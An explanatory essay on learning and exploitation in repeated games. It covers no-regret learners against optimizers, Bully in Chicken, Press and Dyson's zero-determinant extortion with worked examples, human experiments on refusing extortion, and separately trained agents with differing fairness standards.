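
The optimizer's extra profit doesn't lower the learner's payoff here, which is also near 0 under the leader's outcome. In other games it does. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an earlier auction result in which a seller changes the auction over time and takes everything the item is worth to a bidder who learns this way. The paper also cites work on contracts where both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate.

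The optimizer can exceed the leader's outcome only if it has some idea of how the learner learns. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies optimizers that receive advice about the learner's algorithm.

### Why low swap regret sets a cap

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer can't average more than the leader's outcome, apart from an amount per round that tends to zero. For each action b, α denotes the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner played b. If b were clearly worse than another reply to α, switching to that reply in those rounds would have reduced the learner's losses. A learner with low swap regret rarely plays such actions, so in nearly all rounds b is a best response to the corresponding α. The optimizer could have had the same average payoff in those rounds by committing to α from the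 start, so that payoff can't exceed the leader's outcome, and neither can its average over all rounds.

The cap may take a long time to have much effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the optimizer's payoff falls to the leader's outcome very slowly. Games with private information or several stages also require a stronger condition than low swap regret, and *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) provides one.

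Deng and colleagues prove the same cap for any no-regret learner in two kinds of games. If the players' payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome, the leader's outcome is an ordinary equilibrium, so commitment brings no advantage. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that in such games an optimizer who knows the learner's update rule can still extract nearly as much as the standard regret bounds allow, but with suitable settings the amount per round also shrinks toward zero.

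The cap also applies whenever the learner has only two actions. Only three replacement rules then change the learner's play: always use the first action, always use the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so low external regret implies low swap regret.

Chicken is a game of this kind. Every no-regret learner is as well protected there as a no-swap-regret learner, but Bully still gets 4. The cap doesn't help the learner because 4 is both what the leader gets and the highest payoff in the game.

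### What better algorithms guarantee

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues looked for a better way to rank learning algorithms. They assume that the learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if it earns the learner at least as much whatever the optimizer's payoffs are, and clearly more in some cases. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it. This compares algorithms by the learner's payoffs alone, unlike the Pareto-optimality of outcomes, which concerns both players.

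An algorithm's *menu* is the set of long-run patterns of play that an optimizer can bring about against it. The optimizer chooses the pattern that gives it the highest payoff. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu and are Pareto-optimal, while multiplicative weights and related algorithms are dominated in some games. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and they can give the learner very different payoffs against the same optimizer.

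Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that the menu of every no-regret algorithm includes the whole no-swap-regret menu. In Chicken, this means that no algorithm that guarantees no regret against every opponent can also guarantee a fair share. A no-regret learner must swerve against an opponent that always dares, so its menu always includes the outcome that gives the optimizer 4 and the learner 1. The optimizer will choose that outcome because 4 is the most it can get.

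A learner that gives up this guarantee can use more strategies. For example, it could swerve until the optimizer first dares, then dare forever. The optimizer's best response would then be to keep swerving, since it could get no more than 1 per round after daring. But against a driver who keeps daring anyway, the learner would average 0 when it could have had 1 by swerving, a regret of 1 per round.

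DiGiovanni and Tewari's LAFF can incur a loss of this sort, and their theorem allows for it because the regret bound covers opponents with a fixed policy only if the best response to that policy earns LAFF its fairness threshold. An opponent committed to daring doesn't meet this condition. An earlier algorithm, in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019), reaches the egalitarian outcome when both players use it but guarantees only the floor against other opponents.

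*Securing Equal Share* (2024) shows that a standard no-regret method obtains an equal share in symmetric games with several players when all the opponents follow the same fixed strategy. The proof requires that some action earn at least an equal share against that strategy. This condition fails in Chicken, where no action earns the equal share of 3 against an opponent committed to daring.

The learner could also try to become the leader. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024), the learner commits to an algorithm, and an optimizer whose preferences the learner is unsure of responds as well as it can. The paper shows how to efficiently compute the best no-regret algorithm. It also constructs an efficient algorithm that need not be no-regret and that maximizes the learner's payoff against the least favourable type of optimizer. This can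 secure more than the ordinary floor, because the optimizer pursues its own interests rather than trying to harm the learner. But a learner that knew it was playing Chicken would commit to daring and collect 4 itself, so the split would still be unfair, now in the learner's favour.

Work from 2026 mostly extends protection against manipulation to harder settings. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where several sellers use learning algorithms and the marketplace's owner plans against all of them. Even if each seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its behaviour over time. The paper constructs algorithms that jointly prevent this, but they must compute an equilibrium among the sellers in every round. It also proves that, under a standard assumption about computational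 difficulty, no fast method can work in all games. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) considers players with limited budgets, where a learner can no longer guarantee low regret.

Collina and colleagues call a learner non-manipulable if the optimizer can do as well with one fixed strategy as with any changing plan. Daring every round is a fixed strategy, so a learner that always yields to it still counts as non-manipulable. The definition doesn't limit how unfair the strategy the optimizer commits to at the start can be.

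### When following a leader is worthwhile

A learner can do well by following a committed player. In Littman and Stone's assurance game, each player's best choice is to match the other, and both score highest when they cooperate. Two learners often settle on mutual defection, which explains their low average of 1.66. Bully's rule leads it to cooperate in every round, and the learner follows. The learner's score works out at about 2.95, slightly more than Bully's 2.85, because each of its occasional random defections loses it 1 point and loses Bully 3.

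Leadership can prevent waste in Chicken too. If neither driver leads, in one equilibrium both dare with probability 1/2, crash in a quarter of the rounds, and average 2 each. A leader who always dares ends the crashes and raises the total payoff from 4 to 5, but the follower's payoff drops from 2 to 1. The gentler leader who dares just over half the time would raise the total to about 5.5 and leave the follower with almost 2. Compared with mutual swerving, even this leader gains 0.5 while the follower loses 1.

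Collina and colleagues offer another reason to value a fixed commitment. Sellers who know less than the marketplace's owner can deal more easily with one constant policy than with an owner who keeps trying to outmanoeuvre them. This helps the sellers, but a constant policy can still be harsh.

How a player comes to lead also matters. The rules of Chicken treat both drivers alike, so neither has a better claim to the leader's payoff of 4. If they took turns leading, each would average 2.5. Littman and Stone note that two clever players might each put off learning for as long as possible so that the other gives in first. If both players run Bully, they crash every round and get 0, less than either could have guaranteed by swerving.

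That risk limits how many people would want to deploy Bully, but it doesn't protect the learners. Suppose a share p of the programs in a population are no-regret learners and the rest are copies of Bully. Bully averages 4p. A learner gets 1 against Bully and, at best, an average of 2.67 against another learner, so its overall average is at most 1 + 1.67p. Bully is therefore more profitable to deploy than a learner whenever learners make up more than about 43% of the population.

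## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and what happens when it is refused

Bully does well in Chicken but gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because learners defect against it. To profit from a cooperator in this game, a player must reward cooperation, but only partly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that do this. A player using one can guarantee itself, say, three times its opponent's share of the surplus, while the opponent still earns the most by cooperating in every round.

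Their examples use the game's best-known payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The floor is 1, and all four fairness rules give each player 3.

### How one player can tie the two scores together

A *memory-one* strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after the player cooperated and its opponent defected, p₃ after the player defected and its opponent cooperated, and p₄ after both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Another well-known strategy, win-stay lose-shift, is (1, 0, 0, 1), so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

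Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives an opponent no advantage over a memory-one player, who remembers only the previous round. However elaborate the opponent's strategy is, some memory-one strategy would have given both players the same average scores.

Let X be the player, Y the opponent, and s_X and s_Y their long-run average scores. Press and Dyson wrote these scores as ratios of determinants (numbers computed from a square table of other numbers) and noticed that X can choose its four probabilities so that one of the determinants is zero whatever Y does. The two scores then always satisfy

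αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

where X has chosen α, β and γ. Press and Dyson therefore call these strategies *zero-determinant* strategies.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, prove the relation above without determinants. After a round in which X cooperated, its probability of cooperating goes from 1 to p₁ or p₂, a change of p₁ − 1 or p₂ − 1. After a round in which X defected, the probability goes from 0 to p₃ or p₄. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because X's probability of cooperating can't keep rising or falling forever. Suppose X has chosen its probabilities so that each change is a fixed multiple of αu_X + βu_Y + γ, where u_X and u_Y are the payoffs in the round just played. Then this sum must also average zero, however Y plays.

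X can use this to fix Y's score at any level between 1 and 3. For example, with the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), Y averages exactly 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, and Y gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and Y gets 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. No strategy of this kind lets X fix its own score.

### Extortion by a factor of three

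An extortioner chooses the relation

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1),

so that its gain over mutual defection is χ times the opponent's gain. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the change in X's probability of cooperating has to be proportional to X's gain in the last round minus three times Y's gain.

| Previous round | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Change in X's probability | Probability that X cooperates |
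|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only Y defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson divide by 26, but any divisor of 13 or more would work. A larger divisor makes X change its behaviour more slowly but doesn't affect the relation between the scores.

If Y cooperates in every round, X defects after 4/26 of the rounds in which it cooperated and cooperates after 7/26 of the rounds in which it defected. In the long run, X therefore cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. X's gain of 2.73 over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times Y's gain of 0.91, as intended. Compared with steady mutual cooperation, X is better off by 0.73 and Y is worse off by 1.09.

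X usually cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperates after taking advantage of Y, so its strategy doesn't look especially aggressive. Without doing the calculation, Y could easily mistake it for a slightly unreliable version of tit for tat, which belongs to the same family, with χ = 1.

### Why the opponent does best by cooperating

Y gets a quarter of the total surplus whatever it does, so it can only raise its own score by raising the total. Because the changes in X's behaviour must cancel out, the shares of the different outcomes must also satisfy

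4 × (both cooperate) + 13 × (only Y defects) = 7 × (only X defects).

Every long game against this extortioner is therefore some mixture of three patterns.

| Pattern | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 rounds of mutual cooperation for every 4 in which only X defects | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 7 rounds in which only Y defects for every 13 in which only X defects | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Mutual defection in every round | 1 | 1 |

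Y gets its highest average score by always cooperating. If Y defects while X cooperates, Y gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but the chance that X cooperates in the next round drops from 11/13 to 1/2, and Y's later losses outweigh the gain.

A greedier extortioner leaves Y less. At χ = 5, if Y always cooperates, X scores 3.94 and Y scores 1.59. As χ grows without limit, X's score approaches 13/3, Y's approaches the floor of 1, and X cooperates in close to a third of the rounds. The exploiter who knew the guarded Row's threshold drove Row to the same point. Near that limit, cooperating is still Y's best response, but Y gains almost nothing from it.

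An opponent that keeps adjusting its strategy towards higher payoffs should therefore end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson found this in every simulation they ran but didn't prove it. Chen and Zinger later proved it for games without discounting, and *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extended the proof to players who value future payoffs less. The extended proof assumes that X never changes its strategy and that a round in which only one player defects has a higher total payoff than mutual defection (5 compared with 2 here). Players must also be patient enough, which for χ = 3 means a discount factor of at least 9/13, or about 0.69. Below that, X's opening defection gives it more than three times Y's gain, and the later rounds count for too little to correct the ratio.

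The no-regret learners described earlier would avoid this trap, but both sides would end up with payoffs near 1. Their measure of regret ignores retaliation, so they would defect almost every time. An extortioner can lead opponents into full cooperation only when those opponents compare the long-run results of whole strategies.

Press and Dyson also consider an opponent, Y, who realizes that X could change its strategy. Y may refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will lower χ. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. X loses three points for every point that Y gives up by refusing. But if X has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", Y gives up those points without getting a lower χ.

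### Extortioners in a population

Extortioners score well against cooperators, but if successful strategies spread, extortioners start to meet each other. When each player must get three times the other's surplus, neither can have any surplus, and both end up with 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied extortion in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains b. Extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist in the ratio c(χ − 1) to b + c. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, a third of the population would be extortioners. The mixture doesn't last once other strategies appear, because tit for tat, constant defection and win-stay-lose-shift can each invade it.

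Extortioners can still help cooperation to emerge. Win-stay, lose-shift cannot easily enter a population of constant defectors, because it keeps offering cooperation to players who never return it. An extortioner among defectors earns exactly what they earn, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once they have displaced most of the defectors, win-stay, lose-shift can take over if the population has more than 1 + χ members. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund therefore describe extortioners as catalysts. Tit for tat can also be a catalyst.

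In simulations where mutants could adopt any memory-one strategy, extortion became common only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer. In a small group, a player can succeed by doing better than its few rivals even if its own payoff is low.

When the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers or a host species and the microbes living inside it, extortioners never meet each other. But once their opponents cooperate unconditionally, defecting every time earns 5 while extortion earns 3.73, so an extortioner that adapts quickly will switch to constant defection and its opponents will stop cooperating. Extortion lasts only if the extortioners adapt more slowly than the other side. In the model of hosts and microbes, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and took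 more than 90% of the surplus.

The zero-determinant family also includes *generous* strategies. A generous strategy uses mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection as the baseline for both scores, and its user accepts the larger part of any shortfall. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies do well in all but the smallest populations. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, all starting as extortioners and limited to zero-determinant strategies, and the populations moved towards generosity on average. When all memory-one strategies were available, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

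A calculation with the original payoffs shows why. Suppose a generous player enforces 3 − s_G = 3(3 − s_E), so that it falls short of 3 by three times as much as its opponent, and it meets an extortioner with χ = 3. Both relations hold only if the extortioner averages 2.5 and the generous player 1.5, so the extortioner wins the match. But two generous players average 3 each, and two extortioners average 1 each. A lone extortioner in a large generous population therefore earns 2.5 while nearly everyone else earns about 3, and a lone generous player in a large population of extortioners earns 1.5 while they earn about 1. With these two strategies, a lone extortioner earns more than the others only in groups of two or three, and it earns the same in a group of four.

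Stewart and Plotkin's condition also limits how generous a strategy can be. In a population of 100 under weak selection, a generous strategy resists replacement only if the opponent's shortfall is at least 0.51 times the generous player's. The strategy in the calculation above has a ratio of 1/3, so it is too forgiving. A mutant that cooperated with its own kind and exploited this forgiveness could replace it. Stewart and Plotkin also found strategies that can replace win-stay, lose-shift, the most successful strategy in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

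### People who refused to cooperate

Evolutionary models leave out people's possible objections to an unfair split even when accepting it would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, reports that the payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, ten times the standard values.

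| Program | Factor | Probabilities of cooperating (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 16 | 23.7 cents |

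The strongly extortionate program uses the same factor as the worked example, with a divisor of 13 instead of 26. If the students had always cooperated, it would have earned about 37 cents per round and the generous programs 30. Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than either generous program. On average, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

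The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and in 67.7% with generous programs. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortioners, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A third of the students who faced an extortioner refused to cooperate at all in the last ten rounds, compared with one of the 30 who faced a generous program.

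Refusing cost the students money. Those who played against the strongly extortionate program earned €17.65 on average, including a €10 fee for turning up. Without the fee, that is about 13 cents per round, compared with about 19 cents if they had cooperated fully. Comparing students with one another, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski estimated that cooperating in 10% fewer rounds cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. The ratio, about 2.6, is close to the factor of 3 that the program enforced. When an extortioner keeps its gain at three times its opponent's, the opponent can punish it by giving up a third of what the extortioner loses.

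It's less clear why the students refused. They may not have had time to learn that cooperating earned more. But the generous programs were just as complicated, and the money at stake was similar. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raised a student's average from 10 to 19 cents against the strong extortioner and from about 22 to 30 against the strongly generous program. More than half of the participants said afterwards that they had thought about equality. But they cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in only 22% after it had defected. Someone who just copies the program's last move would cooperate less with an extortioner without noticing that the overall split was unfair. This habit protects people from extortion about as well as a sense of fairness would, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

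### People who gave in

Two years later, an experiment with the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies had a different outcome. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University in China and divided them into eight groups of 32. The groups differed in which strategy they faced, whether they played at least 60 rounds or at least 500, and whether they were told that they were facing a fixed computer program or only that they had a fixed opponent.

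| Length and information | Which program earned more |
|---|---|
| 500 rounds, students knew about the program | Extortionate (2.94 compared with 2.26) |
| 60 rounds, students knew | No significant difference |
| 500 rounds, students didn't know | Generous |
| 60 rounds, students didn't know | Generous |

In the long games where students knew about the program, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Over the final 60 rounds, the extortioners averaged 3.13.

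Because the programs enforce a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, we can estimate that the students earned about 1.65 per round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. The extortioner earned more than the generous program in these games, but the combined payoff of program and student was lower, at about 4.6 per round compared with 5.0.

Extortion worked only when the students played many rounds and knew their opponent was a program. When they played 500 rounds without knowing this, their cooperation declined. Knowing it wasn't enough in a 60-round game, presumably because the program's moves are partly random and 60 rounds are too few to work out which behaviour earns more.

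Knowing that the opponent is a program might make people give in for at least two reasons. A person who refuses an unfair deal may hope that the other side will relent, which a fixed program can't do. People may also care less about fairness when no human profits at their expense. Wang and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, but their design changes both factors at once. They ask whether people would respond in the same way to a human who followed a fixed strategy. If the hope of a concession is what matters, a company or state agency with a policy it can't be persuaded to change could extort people as successfully as the program did, an application that Wang and colleagues suggest.

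The result contradicts the earlier experiment less than the two titles suggest. Under the conditions used in Kiel and Hamburg, 60 rounds and no information about the opponent, Wang and colleagues also found that generosity earned more.

### When people extort each other

Some experiments use human extortioners, who, unlike programs, can lose their nerve or their temper. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to get more than their partners, but they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. This agrees with the evolutionary models, in which extortion isn't a best response to a full cooperator because the extortioner would earn more by always defecting.

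Unequal power helps extortioners too. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compares 13 players in the stronger position who behaved like extortioners with 16 who did not. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and the others 22.1. The extortioners' partners got 16.1 cents, while the others' partners got 22.1, even though the extortioners' partners cooperated at least as much. The players chose for themselves whether to extort, so some of the difference may come from differences between the players or between their partners.

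*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that human extortioners did not become more cooperative over 49 rounds, even though their partners often responded by defecting, which lowered the partners' own earnings. The experiment paid some players a €10 bonus for outdoing others. Without the bonus, the extortioners earned less than the generous players in a comparison group, but with it they earned more. An extortioner that wants to beat its partner, or is paid to, has little reason to respond to punishment that hurts both sides.

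People may choose extortioners to represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups had to reach a shared target, and participants voted for representatives who put their own subgroup first. The paper suggests that voters wanted someone steadfast enough to make the other subgroups cover any missing contributions.

### Refusal that makes extortion unprofitable

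Press and Dyson fix the extortioner's strategy and let the opponent adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fix the opponent's strategy and ask which extortion factor χ would give the extortioner the highest payoff. They call the opponent's strategy *unbending* if the extortioner's score falls whenever it raises χ, and if neither player's score depends on how quickly the extortioner changes its behaviour (the divisor in the worked example). Against such a strategy, the extortioner earns most by lowering χ towards 1, where its demand becomes an equal split.

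A generous strategy enforces the same relation between the two players' scores whatever its opponent does. The generous player from the earlier calculation enforces 3 − s_G = 3(3 − s_E), and the extortioner enforces s_E − 1 = χ(s_G − 1). Solving the two equations gives s_E = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1), so the extortioner's score falls as χ rises. The table lists the extortioner's score first.

| χ | Against a player who always cooperates | Against the generous player |
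|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.71, 2.14 |
| 2 | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.6, 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.43, 1.29 |

Each increase in χ earns the extortioner more against the unconditional cooperator but less against the generous player. The generous strategy forgives some defections but withdraws enough cooperation to make a higher demand unprofitable, so its name is slightly misleading in this setting.

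The last column also contains the price of refusing. At χ = 3, the generous player gets 1.5, when it could have had 1.91 by giving in. If the extortioner never changes, that loss of 0.41 per round is permanent. If the extortioner eventually moves to χ = 1, the generous player gains 1.09 per round compared with giving in, so three rounds on fair terms make up for eight rounds of refusal. Tit for tat would be a harsher way to refuse. It always ends up with the same average score as its opponent, and the only way to combine that with a factor of 3 is for both to get 1. (A player could also refuse with a probability that rises with the unfairness of the demand.)

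Who adapts and who stays fixed therefore decides which result applies. With χ = 3 at the start and the extortioner's score again listed first, the long-run outcomes are:

| | Opponent adapts | Opponent keeps to the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner stays fixed | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Extortioner adapts χ | Depends on who adapts faster | 3, 3 |

Each side wants the other to adapt, as each driver in Chicken wants the other to swerve. In the model of hosts and microbes, where both sides adapt, the side that adapted more slowly had the advantage. A player who refuses to adapt can change an extortioner's behavior only if the extortioner cares about its own payoff, can tell that a high χ is reducing it, and is free to change. The fixed computer programs in the experiments met none of these conditions, and the human extortioners with a bonus for winning did not meet the first.

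Adapting extortioners might also try strategies other than extortion. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu study a donation game in which the adapting player can use any strategy that responds to the other player's last move. They prove that, against one class of unbending strategies, the adapting player earns the most by always answering cooperation with cooperation whenever the benefit is at least 1.62 (the golden ratio) times the cost. When the benefit is smaller, the adapting player can earn more by always defecting.

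Even with a large benefit, a player that improves by small steps may never reach full cooperation. In one of their examples, the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and the unbending strategy is (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). If the adapting player never cooperates after a defection and cooperates less than a fifth of the time after cooperation, small increases in its cooperation lower its payoff. It therefore drifts to constant defection, where, by their formulas, it averages 1.29 instead of the 2 it would get from full cooperation. The unbending player averages −0.43, so an unbending strategy can still do worse than the 0 it could guarantee by always defecting.

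Whether an opponent can outscore an extortioner also depends on the game's payoffs. In the standard version, the players' combined payoff is higher when one defects than when both do, and no opponent can outscore an extortioner in their match. Chen and Fu point out that an opponent can do so when the combined payoff is lower with one defector than with two. In one of their games, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −3. An extortioner with χ = 2 that reacts as fast as the rules allow would average −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which would average −0.23. The extortioner does worse because its strategy holds its average at twice its opponent's, which is negative here.

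*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies unbending players in an evolving population. Simulated players occupy a square grid and play the standard game with four neighbours. When a player dies, its neighbours compete to fill its place, and those with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to succeed. Players use unconditional cooperation, extortion, or an unbending strategy called PSO Gambler, which was found by an automated search for strong strategies. When the extortion factor χ is 1, each strategy makes up about a third of the population in the long run. When χ is 4, PSO Gambler is the most common, unconditional cooperators also stay above a third, and extortioners fall below a third. Without PSO Gambler, extortioners with a large χ can reach about half of the population.

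PSO Gambler earns less in every match with an extortioner than an unconditional cooperator would, but it also leaves the extortioner with much less. By a calculation from its published probabilities, it gets about 1.22 per round against an extortioner with χ = 4, while a cooperator gets 1.71. The extortioner gets 1.88 against PSO Gambler and 3.86 against the cooperator. On a grid where neighbours compete for the same places, lowering a rival's payoff that much outweighs the loss, and PSO Gamblers also get 3 from each other. Refusal in this model makes extortioners rarer but never makes them lower their demands, because χ is the same for all of them throughout a simulation.

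## Separately trained agents with different standards of fairness

An agent needs a standard of fairness to refuse an unfair demand, but in asymmetric games the four fairness rules can favour different players. Stastny and colleagues study what happens in these games when, for example, two companies train their agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule.

### A game in which the rules disagree

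In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. They choose at the same time, and both get nothing if their choices differ. In the asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues use, Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky.

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

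Going to either concert together is an equilibrium, and both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. This makes the game a *bargaining problem*, which is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. The players could also decide by tossing a coin that both can see.

| Outcome | Row | Column | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
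| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the Nash rule selects the coin toss. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the coin toss too, because it gives each player three quarters of the most that player could get.

These results use 0 as both disagreement values because the players get 0 when they fail to match. Their floors are higher, since Row can guarantee itself 4/3 by choosing Bach a third of the time, and Column can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. With the floors as disagreement values, the egalitarian rule would have the players choose Bach in two of every nine rounds, giving Row an average of about 2.44 and Column about 1.78. The other three rules would select the same outcomes as before. Two players who call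 themselves egalitarian could therefore disagree about which baseline to use.

In a symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a shared coin toss is an obvious compromise because it gives each player 2.5 on average and maximizes their total. The asymmetric game has no outcome that satisfies every rule.

Neither player is tempted to defect here, because neither gains by failing to match. But if Row insists on Bach for the sake of the total and Column insists on Stravinsky for the sake of equality, both get 0 in every round, even though each would prefer the other's concert to none. They also get 0 if each follows the rule that favours the other, with Row choosing Stravinsky and Column choosing Bach.

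### Tit for tat for a chosen standard

Stastny and colleagues tested agents based on approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed it for games where cooperating takes a long series of moves, so that an agent can't simply copy the opponent's last action. It works as follows:

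1. During training, the agent learns a cooperative policy for both players, which maximizes the sum of their payoffs, and a separate policy for punishing the opponent.
2. After each of the opponent's moves, the agent estimates how much more the opponent gained than it would have by following the cooperative policy. It adds this amount to a running total.
3. While the total is below a threshold, the agent cooperates. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent punishes the opponent for long enough to cost it more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

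Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies divide the payoffs in the same way. They acknowledged that without this assumption, players must also agree on how to split the gains, and they left that problem open. But they noted that a designer could replace the sum of payoffs with another objective and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Stastny and colleagues did this and called the result amTFT(w), where w is the welfare function that the cooperative policy maximizes. They also made the punishment harsher by having it minimize the opponent's reward.

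They compared two welfare functions, the plain sum of the players' rewards and a version that subtracts a penalty when their recent rewards are unequal. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the function with the penalty selects (2, 2), as the egalitarian rule does.

### From self-play to cross-play

Stastny and colleagues compared *self-play*, in which agents play against partners they trained with, to *cross-play*, in which they meet agents from a separate training run. They tested four repeated games, using amTFT(w) and LOLA, a learning method in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what its opponent learns.

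Two of the games take place on a grid. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player each get 1 for picking up any coin but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. The asymmetric bargaining version has Cooperation coins, which the players can only pick up together and which benefit one player more than the other, and Disagreement coins, which only the player of the matching colour can pick up. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, while a rule designed to promote equality lets the player who gains less from it sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

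| Game | Temptation to defect? | Do fairness rules disagree? | Result in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | Agents usually still cooperated |
| Coin Game | Yes | No | Agents usually still cooperated |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes | Slightly worse with the same rule, much worse with different rules |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes | Slightly worse with the same rule, much worse with different rules for amTFT(w) |

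To compare games with different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over failed cooperation each pair achieved. They used whichever tested welfare function gave the pair the higher score, so a pair that settled on either (4, 1) or (2, 2) counts as fully successful. Low scores mean that the players wasted payoff, regardless of how they divided it.

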